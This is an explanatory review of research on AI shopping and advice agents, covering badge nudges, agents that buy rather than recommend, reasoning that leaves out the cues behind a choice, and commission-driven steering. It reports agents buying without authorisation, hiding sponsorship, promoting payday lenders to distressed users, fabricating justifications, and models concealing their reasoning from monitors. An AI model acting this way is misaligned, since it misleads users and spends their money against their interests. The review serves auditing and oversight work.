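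They then repeated the experiment with pairs that had the same rating, and again with those pairs edited to have the same price too. The table gives the percentage-point increase in a product's chance of being chosen when it had the nudge.

| Model | Original pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 34 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
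| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The nudge mattered more when the products differed less. Cherep and colleagues think the agents follow a rough hierarchy: they choose by rating first, then by price if the ratings are equal, and by the nudge if nothing else separates the products. Llama 4 Maverick fits the first part of this well, since its preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93 once ratings were equal. How much a badge matters to an agent therefore depends on the products being compared. It could settle a choice between two machines that both cost £429, but do nothing for a machine with a clearly worse rating.

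Once a product was clearly cheaper, cutting its price further did little to raise its chances of being chosen. This fits poorly with the conditional logit model in ACES, which assumes that each further percentage cut has as much effect as the last, and it is another reason to treat the 92% as a rough guide.

The researchers also gave 30 people the same choices. A nudge raised a product's chances of being chosen by 9.9 points, and a higher rating raised them by only 5, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the agents were much more sensitive to ratings. The researchers conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people on every measure. This slightly overstates the results, because with the original pairs, nudges moved o3 and GPT-5 Mini slightly less than they moved people. Thirty people is also a small sample for estimating how people in general shop.

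As with ACES, a sentence from the user could change the result completely. An expert's endorsement had almost no effect when the agents were told that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. When they were told that the user valued these recommendations highly, they followed the endorsement nearly every time and mostly ignored price and rating.

Cherep and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the reasoning and notes the agents wrote while shopping and list the factors that seemed to decide each choice. Overall, these factors matched the measured effects fairly well. The researchers still trust the experiment more, because written reasoning may not reflect how the model decided and GPT-4o may have misread it. A match across thousands of runs also does not show that the reasoning was accurate in any particular run.

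### From recommending to buying

ACES and ABxLab study which product an agent picks. A user whose agent has just spent £429 may instead want to know why it went ahead without asking. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) kept the product fixed and studied what led an agent to buy it rather than just recommend it.

The researchers gave 16 models a short description of a shopper, a product that suited them, its price compared with the shopper's limit, the return policy and the stock level. In the starting version, everything favoured buying. They then changed one fact at a time. They also varied the user's standing instruction in five steps. The strictest version told the agent to buy only if it was certain, and the loosest told it to just buy the best match.

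That instruction had a very large effect. Even when everything favoured the purchase, the share of runs in which the agents went ahead rose from 34% under the most cautious wording to 97% under the most permissive. Small changes of wording that did not alter the meaning had much less effect. The other facts mattered to very different degrees:

- **The spending limit:** under the three more permissive instructions, the agents bought at least 91% of the time whether the price was 12% or 90% of the shopper's limit. At 20% over the limit, they almost never bought.
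- **Missing evidence:** some descriptions said nothing about the point the shopper cared about, such as whether a shoe ran narrow, or gave conflicting reviews. Under the most cautious instruction the agents never bought these clothes and shoes. Under the most permissive, they bought them 40% of the time.
- **Scarcity:** under the most permissive instruction, a low-stock warning raised purchases made on weak evidence by 12 percentage points on average, and by 40 for one model.
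- **Taste:** the agents bought 89% of the time even when the description said the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste.

The instruction's effect also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 and most of the Gemini models held back when the evidence was weak, almost regardless of the instruction, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini stopped holding back once the instruction allowed it.

Each agent also had to record whether the evidence was missing, conflicting or sufficient. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the agent had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting, so it would be wrong to explain those purchases as misreadings of the page.

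Shimizu and colleagues compared the agents with 15 people, who imagined themselves as the shopper and said how much they would let an agent do. Even when everything favoured the purchase, 37 of their 63 answers withheld permission to buy automatically. This is weak evidence about what limits agents should have, because the participants disagreed considerably, two of them had co-written the paper, and none was spending real money. It is better evidence that many people would set much stricter limits than the agents that bought more readily.

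The set-up also pushed the agents towards buying. In the basic version, the developer's instructions said that the user had delegated the purchase and that stopping at a recommendation left the task unfinished. When the researchers asked only for a suggestion, the agents made a recommendation and did not buy. So if an agent buys a washing machine without checking with the user first, much of the reason may be a developer's instruction that the user has never read.

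### A thousand invented investors

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested how AI investment advice varies with the client. They invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each from the same 20 products. The clients differed in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependants, investment timeline, risk tolerance and several other respects. The researchers drew these characteristics so that they covered the full range of each and were almost uncorrelated, which made it easier to separate their effects. In real life, older people tend to have more savings, so it is hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to a client's age or savings.

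The researchers then fitted surrogate models, which are simpler models that learn to predict an opaque model's output from the same inputs. Here, the surrogates used facts about a client to predict, for example, how much of the client's money the language model would put into shares. For each type of investment, the researchers tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a form of linear regression. They kept whichever predicted better on clients it had not seen. Both methods score how much each fact contributed to the predictions.

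Dividing these scores by their total gives each fact j a share sⱼ of the predictive weight. To measure how far a decision depended on just a few facts, Ross and Lo added up the squares of the shares:

FC = Σⱼ sⱼ²

Feature concentration (FC) is the sum of the squared weights of the facts behind a decision. It is 0.1 if ten facts each carry 10% of the weight (10 × 0.1²), and 1 if one fact carries all of it. GPT-4o's allocation to shares depended mainly on one questionnaire answer, self-reported risk tolerance, which carried 88.2% of the weight. The square of that weight is 0.778, and the remaining facts add about 0.002, which gives an FC of 0.780.

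An FC score means little if the surrogate predicts badly, because the score then describes a model that behaves differently from the real one. Here the surrogate fit well, accounting for 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's allocations to shares.

| Model | Shares | Bonds | Shares, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 63% |
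| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | 51% |

*Share of predictive weight carried by self-reported risk tolerance, according to Ross and Lo.*

Ross and Lo summarise the result as 57 to 88% of predictive weight across most models. In their detailed figures, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano fit that range, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini fall below it for both shares and bonds. Risk tolerance was still the most important fact for every model in both cases.

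Web search helped only in some cases. It halved the weight GPT-4o gave to risk tolerance in decisions about cash, but increased the weight GPT-5.4 Mini gave it in decisions about shares. It also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios vary less from client to client, perhaps because the models were all reading about the same current products. The models almost never searched unless the prompt required it.

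Ross and Lo had two other language models compare rationales written with and without web search for 100 clients. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the judges rated the version with web search as more relevant to the individual client 87% of the time. Yet its portfolios were less individual with web search, which a client could not have known from reading one of these rationales.

### LIME and SHAP

Ross and Lo's surrogates describe how a model treats a whole population of clients. LIME and SHAP, the best-known feature attribution methods, instead score each input's influence on a single output.

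LIME fits a surrogate model around one case. To explain the purchase of the £429 machine, it would make many slightly altered copies of the results page, for example with a badge removed or a price changed, and record what the agent chose for each. It would then fit a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original page, and use that model's coefficients as the explanation. The coefficients apply only near the original page, and they can change if someone makes the copies differently or defines "close" differently.

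SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a prize fairly among players who won it together. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. The order matters because a feature's effect can depend on which others have already been added.

The ACES coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 can serve as an example. Take a listing in the bottom row with no badge and a 10% chance of selection:

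| Listing | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| Bottom row, no badge | 10.0% |
| Bottom row, badge | 24.3% |
| Top row, no badge | 27.4% |
| Top row, badge | 52.2% |

The badge adds 14.3 points if it comes before the move to the top row and 24.8 points if it comes after. SHAP assigns the badge the average, about 19.5 points. The same method assigns the top row about 22.7 points, and the two together account for the full rise of 42.2 points.

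With two features, there are four combinations to test. A page with eight listings and five features each has 40 features, which gives about a trillion combinations, so practical versions of SHAP test a sample of them. Someone also has to decide what it means to remove a feature such as a price, since agents don't normally see a listing without one. Applying either method to a whole trajectory is harder, because each altered step changes the pages the agent sees next.

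### Should risk tolerance dominate?

A defender of the models could reply to Ross and Lo that risk tolerance should drive the choice between shares and bonds. Standard portfolio theory gives it a central role, and an adviser who put a nervous client's savings into shares would be advising them badly. Fieberg and colleagues tested 32 language models on 64 investor profiles, found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate.

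Ross and Lo answer that self-reported risk tolerance is a poor measure of what people want, since they overstate it when markets are rising, understate it after losses, and may answer the same question differently a few months later. More importantly, they say, a suitable recommendation has to reflect a client's capacity to take risks as well as their willingness. A client who describes herself as an aggressive investor but needs the money in two years can't wait for the market to recover.

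They argue only that one answer on a questionnaire shouldn't come close to reproducing the right rule for choosing a portfolio, whatever that rule is. They don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone. The argument is convincing for GPT-4o, where everything except risk tolerance carried 12% of the weight in decisions about shares. It is less convincing for GPT-5.4, where the other facts carried 45%, because nobody has established how much weight those facts should carry.

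High concentration on a single fact can be consistent with good advice. For accounts with tax advantages, the most important fact for all four models was whether the client had an education goal, probably because the menu included a college savings plan, which makes little sense for clients without one.

The weights also depend on the invented clients. Ross and Lo varied income from $15,000 to $920,000 independently of the clients' other characteristics, and a more realistic set of clients might give different weights. They suggest repeating the test with profiles drawn from real financial data. A more direct test of the harm would use clients who call themselves aggressive investors but need their money soon, and count how many the models put heavily into stocks.

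### Why one purchase is harder to explain

All of these experiments measure tendencies. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 bought the £429 machine, which had the "Overall Pick" badge, and the user wants to know whether the badge was the reason. By the ACES estimate, the badge raises such a listing's chance of selection from 10% to 24.3%. The agent would therefore buy the machine about 243 times in 1,000 runs with the badge and about 100 times in 1,000 runs without it. If the badge never puts the agent off, about 143 of the 243 purchases, or 59%, happened because of the badge. The other 41% would have happened without it, and the experiment can't show which group this user's purchase belongs to.

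An auditor can better judge whether the badge decided a particular purchase by rerunning the same agent many times on the page it saw, with and without the badge. If the agent always buys the machine when the badge is shown and never when it is removed, there is little doubt that the badge decided the purchase. If it buys the machine in 70 of 100 runs with the badge and 40 of 100 without it, the auditor has a better estimate of that probability than ACES could give, but still can't be certain. The test requires a saved copy of the page and access to the same version of the model, with the same instructions and settings. The Gemini update shows how quickly an old version can disappear.

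## Tests of whether an agent's stated reasons are true

Rerunning an agent with and without a badge on the page shows whether the badge affects what the agent buys. If the agent also writes out its reasoning, the same reruns can test whether that reasoning is faithful. If the badge decided the purchase, the reasoning should mention it.

### The planted-cue test

In a planted-cue test, researchers ask a model a question, usually multiple-choice, and record its answer. Then they ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the remark. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue.

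Turpin and colleagues popularized the test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position, never mentioned the pattern, and argued in detail for the wrong answers it led them to. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

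Some newer models do much better. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact figures depend on the grading method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also searched the models' text for words that acknowledged the cue. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. The first figure is probably too high, because a keyword search is a loose test and only the best models scored that high overall. The gap matters for shopping because users normally read the agent's closing summary, not its chain of thought.

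Whether a model acknowledges a cue also depends on the kind of cue. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An "Overall Pick" badge looks like a helpful hint, so a shopping agent may not mention it even when it influenced the choice.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

In most of these tests, the cue is in the user's message. A shopping agent more often gets cues from its tools, such as a badge on a page returned by its browser. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called FACE-Eval that compares cues in user messages with cues in tool results.

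FACE-Eval has 5,100 samples, of which 5,000 contain a cue and 100 do not. Each cue suggests the user's politics, approach to ethics, egalitarianism, deference to authority, or level of expertise. In one scenario, the question is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers put the cue in either the user's message or a tool's output, using the same wording in both. Some cues were summaries that stated the preference outright, while others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

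The researchers ran 15 open-weight models and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge each answer and its reasoning separately. They counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm side without the cue. From these they calculated three rates:

- **Cue-following rate (CFR):** the share of all cued answers that follow the preference.
- **Verbalised commitment rate (VCR):** among the answers that follow the preference, the share whose reasoning records a decision to do so.
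- **Unverbalised adoption rate (UAR):** the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without recording that decision.

The third rate follows from the other two:

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

Suppose a model has a CFR of 0.5 and a VCR of 0.4. Of 100 cued answers, 50 follow the preference. The reasoning records the decision in 20 of those and omits it from the other 30, so UAR = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

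This test requires a model to record its decision, which is stricter than requiring it only to mention a cue. A model that notes the user's conservative views and then argues the conservative side, without writing that it is tailoring its answer, passes many older tests but fails this one.

All 15 models recorded their decision less often when the cue came through a tool. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unverbalised adoption was also higher for tool cues on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Both rates are needed because a low VCR does not always mean there is much hidden influence. The OLMo models' reasoning rarely recorded a decision to follow a tool cue, but the models rarely followed one either, so there was little hidden influence. Every model also recorded its decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material.

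Gema and colleagues tried to close the gap by instructing the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and state how it affected the answer. This narrowed the difference in how often models followed a cue without saying so on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help. Making them reason for longer helped OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models but made no consistent difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling.

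The researchers then asked GPT-5.6-Luna to read each transcript and score how far the model had tailored its answer. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random tailored answer a higher score than a random untailored one. Guessing gives 0.5, and GPT-5.6-Luna reached 0.71 to 0.73. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer helped slightly when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained a little from the reasoning in both cases.

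It is unclear how much of this applies to shopping. The cues were about the user's values and expertise, not products, and some tailoring is welcome, such as a simpler answer for a beginner. Each run also had only one tool call, written by the researchers, whereas a shopping agent decides what to look up and may read dozens of pages. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the direction held for all 15 models and with a second judge from another developer.

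### Whether the decision comes before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that a model has already chosen an action when it starts to write its chain of thought. Readers naturally take the chain of thought as the process that led to the action, because it appears first. The researchers gave two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a list of tools and a series of requests, and for each request the model had to decide whether to call a tool.

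The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before it began to reason. They then trained probes, simple formulas that predict from those numbers whether the model will later call a tool. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests.

A predictable decision is not necessarily one the model has already made. If a user asks about the weather and there is a weather tool on the list, anyone could guess what will happen. The researchers therefore interfered with the activations. They averaged the activations from runs that ended in a tool call (μ₊) and from runs that did not (μ₋), and added a multiple of the difference to the model's own activations h:

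v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the model away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, the push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

The models often made up reasons for the reversed decisions. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without the push, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, as if that would start the song. Two other language models classified the reversed decisions. On the main set of requests, they agreed on 58 cases in which the push had led Qwen3-4B to call a tool. In 53 of these, its reasoning relied on invented facts, values or user wishes.

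This is good evidence that a model can write a fluent justification for a decision that something else caused. It is weaker evidence that models ordinarily decide first and reason afterwards. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote, so the push may have taken effect at any point in the reasoning. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning only a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions. Deciding whether to call a tool is also much simpler than choosing between eight washing machines.

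### Where the reasoning and the action part

An agent's stated decision may not follow from its stated reasons, or its action may not match its stated decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured these two failures separately by having language models play poker, where a program can work out a sensible move for every hand.

The agents nearly always did what they said they would. When Wang required them to state their decision on a labelled line, their action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program extracted the decision from ordinary prose instead, the apparent mismatch rose to 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Most of these mismatches were extraction errors, which occurred because the agents had discussed several moves before settling on one. An auditor who compares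 an agent's prose with its actions could easily make the same error.

The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. Wang had the agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the share of the final pot they would have to pay to stay in), the rule for comparing the two, and their decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. It restated the rule to raise if the chance of winning beat the pot odds by more than 5 percentage points, but then called instead of raising, giving as its reason that its hand was marginal.

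Haiku misapplied its own rule in a third of its classifiable errors, and in 99.5% of those cases it played more cautiously than the rule required. Such misapplications made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced its misapplications from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%.

The same check would work on a shopping agent. Suppose it writes that it will buy the cheapest machine that arrives by Friday, notes that the £389 and £429 machines both do, and then buys the £429 one. An auditor can spot the contradiction without access to the model. Passing the check shows only that the agent's reasons fit its decision, and the agent could still have invented them.

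### Whether incomplete reasoning is still informative

Barez and colleagues conclude from studies like these that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's decision. In their view, a faithful account must include every factor that affected the result, and the conclusion must depend on the steps the model wrote down. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat it as a true account of how the model works. They would still use chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

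Zaman and Srivastava replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that planted-cue tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. No short text can record everything a large network computes, and a cue can affect a decision through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. For example, a badge might lead an agent to read the £429 machine's reviews first, and it might then decide to buy because of them. Its written reasoning about the reviews would be part of the cause of the purchase, even if it left out the badge.

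METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, is a good guide to any behaviour complicated enough to need one. It tested models with cues too complicated to exploit without working through them in writing. When the models exploited these cues, their reasoning almost always showed it.

That is reassuring about elaborate misconduct, because an agent that split a purchase across several cards to get round a spending limit would probably have to plan it in writing. But preferring the listing with a badge takes no planning. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their own tasks may also be easy enough that the written reasoning is an optional report. Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between unfaithful and incomplete accounts matters less to a shopper than to a researcher, because if the badge decided the purchase,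 an account that omits it misleads the shopper in either case.

### Frontier models and their internal activity

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models now solve more hard problems with no visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute still thinks that nothing else can yet fully replace visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason silently rises closely with improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If this ability keeps growing, METR's argument will probably cover fewer tasks with each new generation of models.

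Reading a model's reasons from its internal activity would avoid relying on what it writes. The probe that Esakkiraja and colleagues trained does this for a single yes-or-no decision. Newer tools translate internal activity into sentences. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that producing a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but this kind of translation is making progress. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

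These tools need access to the model's internals, which a shopper, a shop or a bank will rarely have when the model is a closed commercial one. Their output is also text about why a model did something, and it could be plausible without being faithful, so it needs testing in the same way as a chain of thought.

### Agents that earn a commission

A company that earns commission on some products can gain from a misleading explanation, whereas nobody stood to gain from one in the tests so far. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking website. The developer's instructions named the airlines that paid the site a commission and encouraged the model to favour them, without ordering it to. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the other.

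Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off, averaging 64% for users in privileged occupations and 49% for those in disadvantaged ones, so the user's job, mentioned in passing, was a hidden cause of the recommendation. Telling the models to consider only the customer's interests helped in many cases but backfired with GPT-5.1, which then often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

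In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it raised a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
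| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

*Averages across user groups and reasoning settings, from figures by Wu and colleagues. The two columns come from separate tests.*

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of these four models and hardly ever described it more favourably than the flight the user had asked for, yet it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A test of how hard a model pushes a product is therefore a poor guide to how openly it explains why, and vice versa.

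The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers from any model. A user who checked every fact would still not have known why the other flight came up. The shopping agents in ACES tended to avoid products tagged "Sponsored" on the page. An instruction from the agent's own developer, which the user never sees, evidently has a different effect.

### Asking for a comparison table

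Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on ten newer open-weight models and two older ones from OpenAI. They also tried adding a short request to the message, which an ordinary user could do.

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
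| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

*Share of runs in which the model recommended the sponsored flight, according to Maier and colleagues.*

The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The most successful request asked for a table but also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well on the open-weight models. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without that instruction. The remedy therefore suits purchases where price matters most. Someone who wants a quiet washing machine that will last can't reduce the choice to one such rule. A table also helps only if it includes the right products, and in this experiment the model was always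 shown the cheaper flight.

The exception is harmful products. When a user described being in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 runs. The open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search, which would also have counted warnings against a lender, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare. They did not test the table request with payday lenders. They argue that people in distress are in no position to compare offers, so the developer's safety training is their only protection.

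The replication by Maier and colleagues also casts some doubt on the disclosure figures from Wu and colleagues. In it, different language models judged the same 1,000 replies for hidden sponsorship. GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had used, found it in 33% of them, while gpt-oss-120b found it in only 5%. The judges agreed much better on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight at all.

### True answers to a skewed question

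An agent's explanation can be faithful to everything the agent knew and still mislead the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows how, using an example with two pairs of headphones. One program asks the shopper a question, and another picks the product without knowing which one has a sponsor.

| Headphones | Quality the question leaves out | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
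|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| B (sponsored) | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

The question is whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both pairs have the same battery score, so the answer can help B but never A, whose strength is a quality the question leaves out. Suppose one shopper gives that quality a weight of 0.68, comfort 0.22 and battery life 0.10, and another gives them 0.22, 0.68 and 0.10. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and the program picks B for both.

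Li measures how well a product suits a shopper by multiplying each score by its weight and taking off a little for the higher price:

U = Σ (weight × score ÷ 10) − (price − lowest price) ÷ 400

For the first shopper, this gives:

- A: 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760
- B: 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 11 ÷ 400 = 0.525

For the second shopper, A scores 0.530 and B scores 0.801. B is therefore right for this shopper and wrong for the first, even though they had identical conversations with the agent.

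If the first shopper asks why, the agent can answer, "You told me comfort mattered more than battery life, and B is the more comfortable pair." This explanation is faithful because it names the evidence that led to the choice. It still misleads the shopper, since someone working for the seller decided what evidence there would be. No test of the program that picked B would reveal the problem, because its reasoning was sound.

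Li then ran 40 simulated cases with questions written by GPT-6 Sol. Neutral questions led to the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the model was told that the platform benefited from one product but that it should remain helpful, the figure stayed at 40%. When Li instructed the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 shoppers ended up with a worse product than they would have got after a neutral question, and none ended up with a better one.

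A language model checked 20 of the recommendations that followed skewed questions and judged every one consistent with the conversation. When asked separately whether the conversations had covered the main trade-off between the products, it judged that none had. An auditor could check for this omission by reading the agent's questions as well as its reasons, preferably alongside the developer's instructions.

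Li invented the shoppers and their preferences, and every pair of products had the same simple structure. The skew appeared only when Li asked for it. The experiment shows that this kind of steering would work and be hard to notice, but not that any company does it.

### Persuading 2,012 book buyers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested commercial steering on real people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot built on one of five frontier models, with instructions that varied by group.

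| What the participant used | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

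*The last column is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.*

The instruction to persuade mattered, while talking to a chatbot made little difference in itself. Labels and a warning lowered the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to the chatbot's arguments.

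The chatbots persuaded mostly by emphasis, describing sponsored books at greater length and tying them to the reader's tastes. They rarely made things up. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that those tactics caused the readers' choices. The finding does fit the flight and headphone experiments, where the user's main problem was what the agent left out.

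After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Those persuaded by a chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. This reading is generous, because more than 60% of every group took the dollar even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Most participants can't have cared much which book they got. People may be harder to steer when they are spending £429 of their own money. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them.

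Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other, so bad choices were easier to identify than with books, which are a matter of taste. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. It was also more effective than human advisers with a financial incentive.

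## Action logs and signed payment records

An auditor who can't rely on an agent's stated reasons can turn to records the model did not write. The main ones are the action log and the signed mandate, a cryptographically signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy and on what terms.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Feature attribution methods such as SHAP explain a single output, but a failed purchase results from a whole sequence of steps, and the user wants to know which one went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution with reading the log directly, using the 50 simulated airline customer-service runs in which agents often lost track of the task.

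GPT-5, acting as the judge, received the log of each run but no information on whether the task had succeeded, and marked which of six rules the agent had broken.

| Rule | Success when the agent kept it | Success when the agent broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the state of the task | 73.5% | 37.5% |
| Act in line with the request | 72% | 52% |
| Follow a coherent plan | 64% | 50% |
| Notice errors and recover | 63% | 62% |
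| Choose the right tool | 61% | 64% |
| Give tools valid inputs | 57% | 70% |

*Airline runs, from figures by Chaduvula and colleagues.*

The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. Acting in line with the request had the most weight, followed by keeping track of the state and giving tools valid inputs. This ranking describes all 50 runs together, so a passenger can't use it to find out what went wrong with one booking. The judge's marks identify the fault in a particular run, and a reader can then look for it in the log. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because SHAP was applied to only six yes-or-no marks per run and couldn't have found the faulty step without data on individual steps.

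The fall from 73.5% to 37.5% is also based on few runs. The agent failed in 9 of the 34 runs where it kept track and in 10 of the 16 where it did not. By a standard significance test, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With six rules to test, the probability that at least one would show such a gap by chance is closer to 15%. These counts imply 31 successful runs, but the paper's summary of the same benchmark gives 28.

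Even a solid gap would only show a correlation, since a difficult task could make an agent lose track and also make it fail for other reasons. In the last row of the table, agents that gave a tool invalid inputs succeeded more often, so it would be risky to treat every mark as a fault. The researchers suggest that these errors were minor and recoverable, or that agents made them while attempting something more complex.

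In a second benchmark, the agent succeeded on only two of 33 tasks that involved gathering information from the web. The judge marked both successful runs as out of line with the request, compared with 77% of the failures, but this comparison means very little with so few successes.

### A packet for the washing machine

Chaduvula and colleagues propose delivering an explanation together with the material needed to check it. Their "minimal explanation packet" contains a readable account, the evidence behind it and the results of checks on it. For the £429 washing machine, it might look like this:

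| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Account | "I bought the £429 machine, which arrives on Friday. I chose it from eight listings on one marketplace. The shop's Overall Pick badge probably affected the choice. A £389 machine could also have arrived by Friday. I told the shop that the delivery crew would have clear access, which you had not confirmed." |
| Evidence | The user's request; the developer's instructions; the model version and settings; saved copies of the results page and product page; every click and form entry, with its time; the payment confirmation |
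| Check: price under £450 | Passed |
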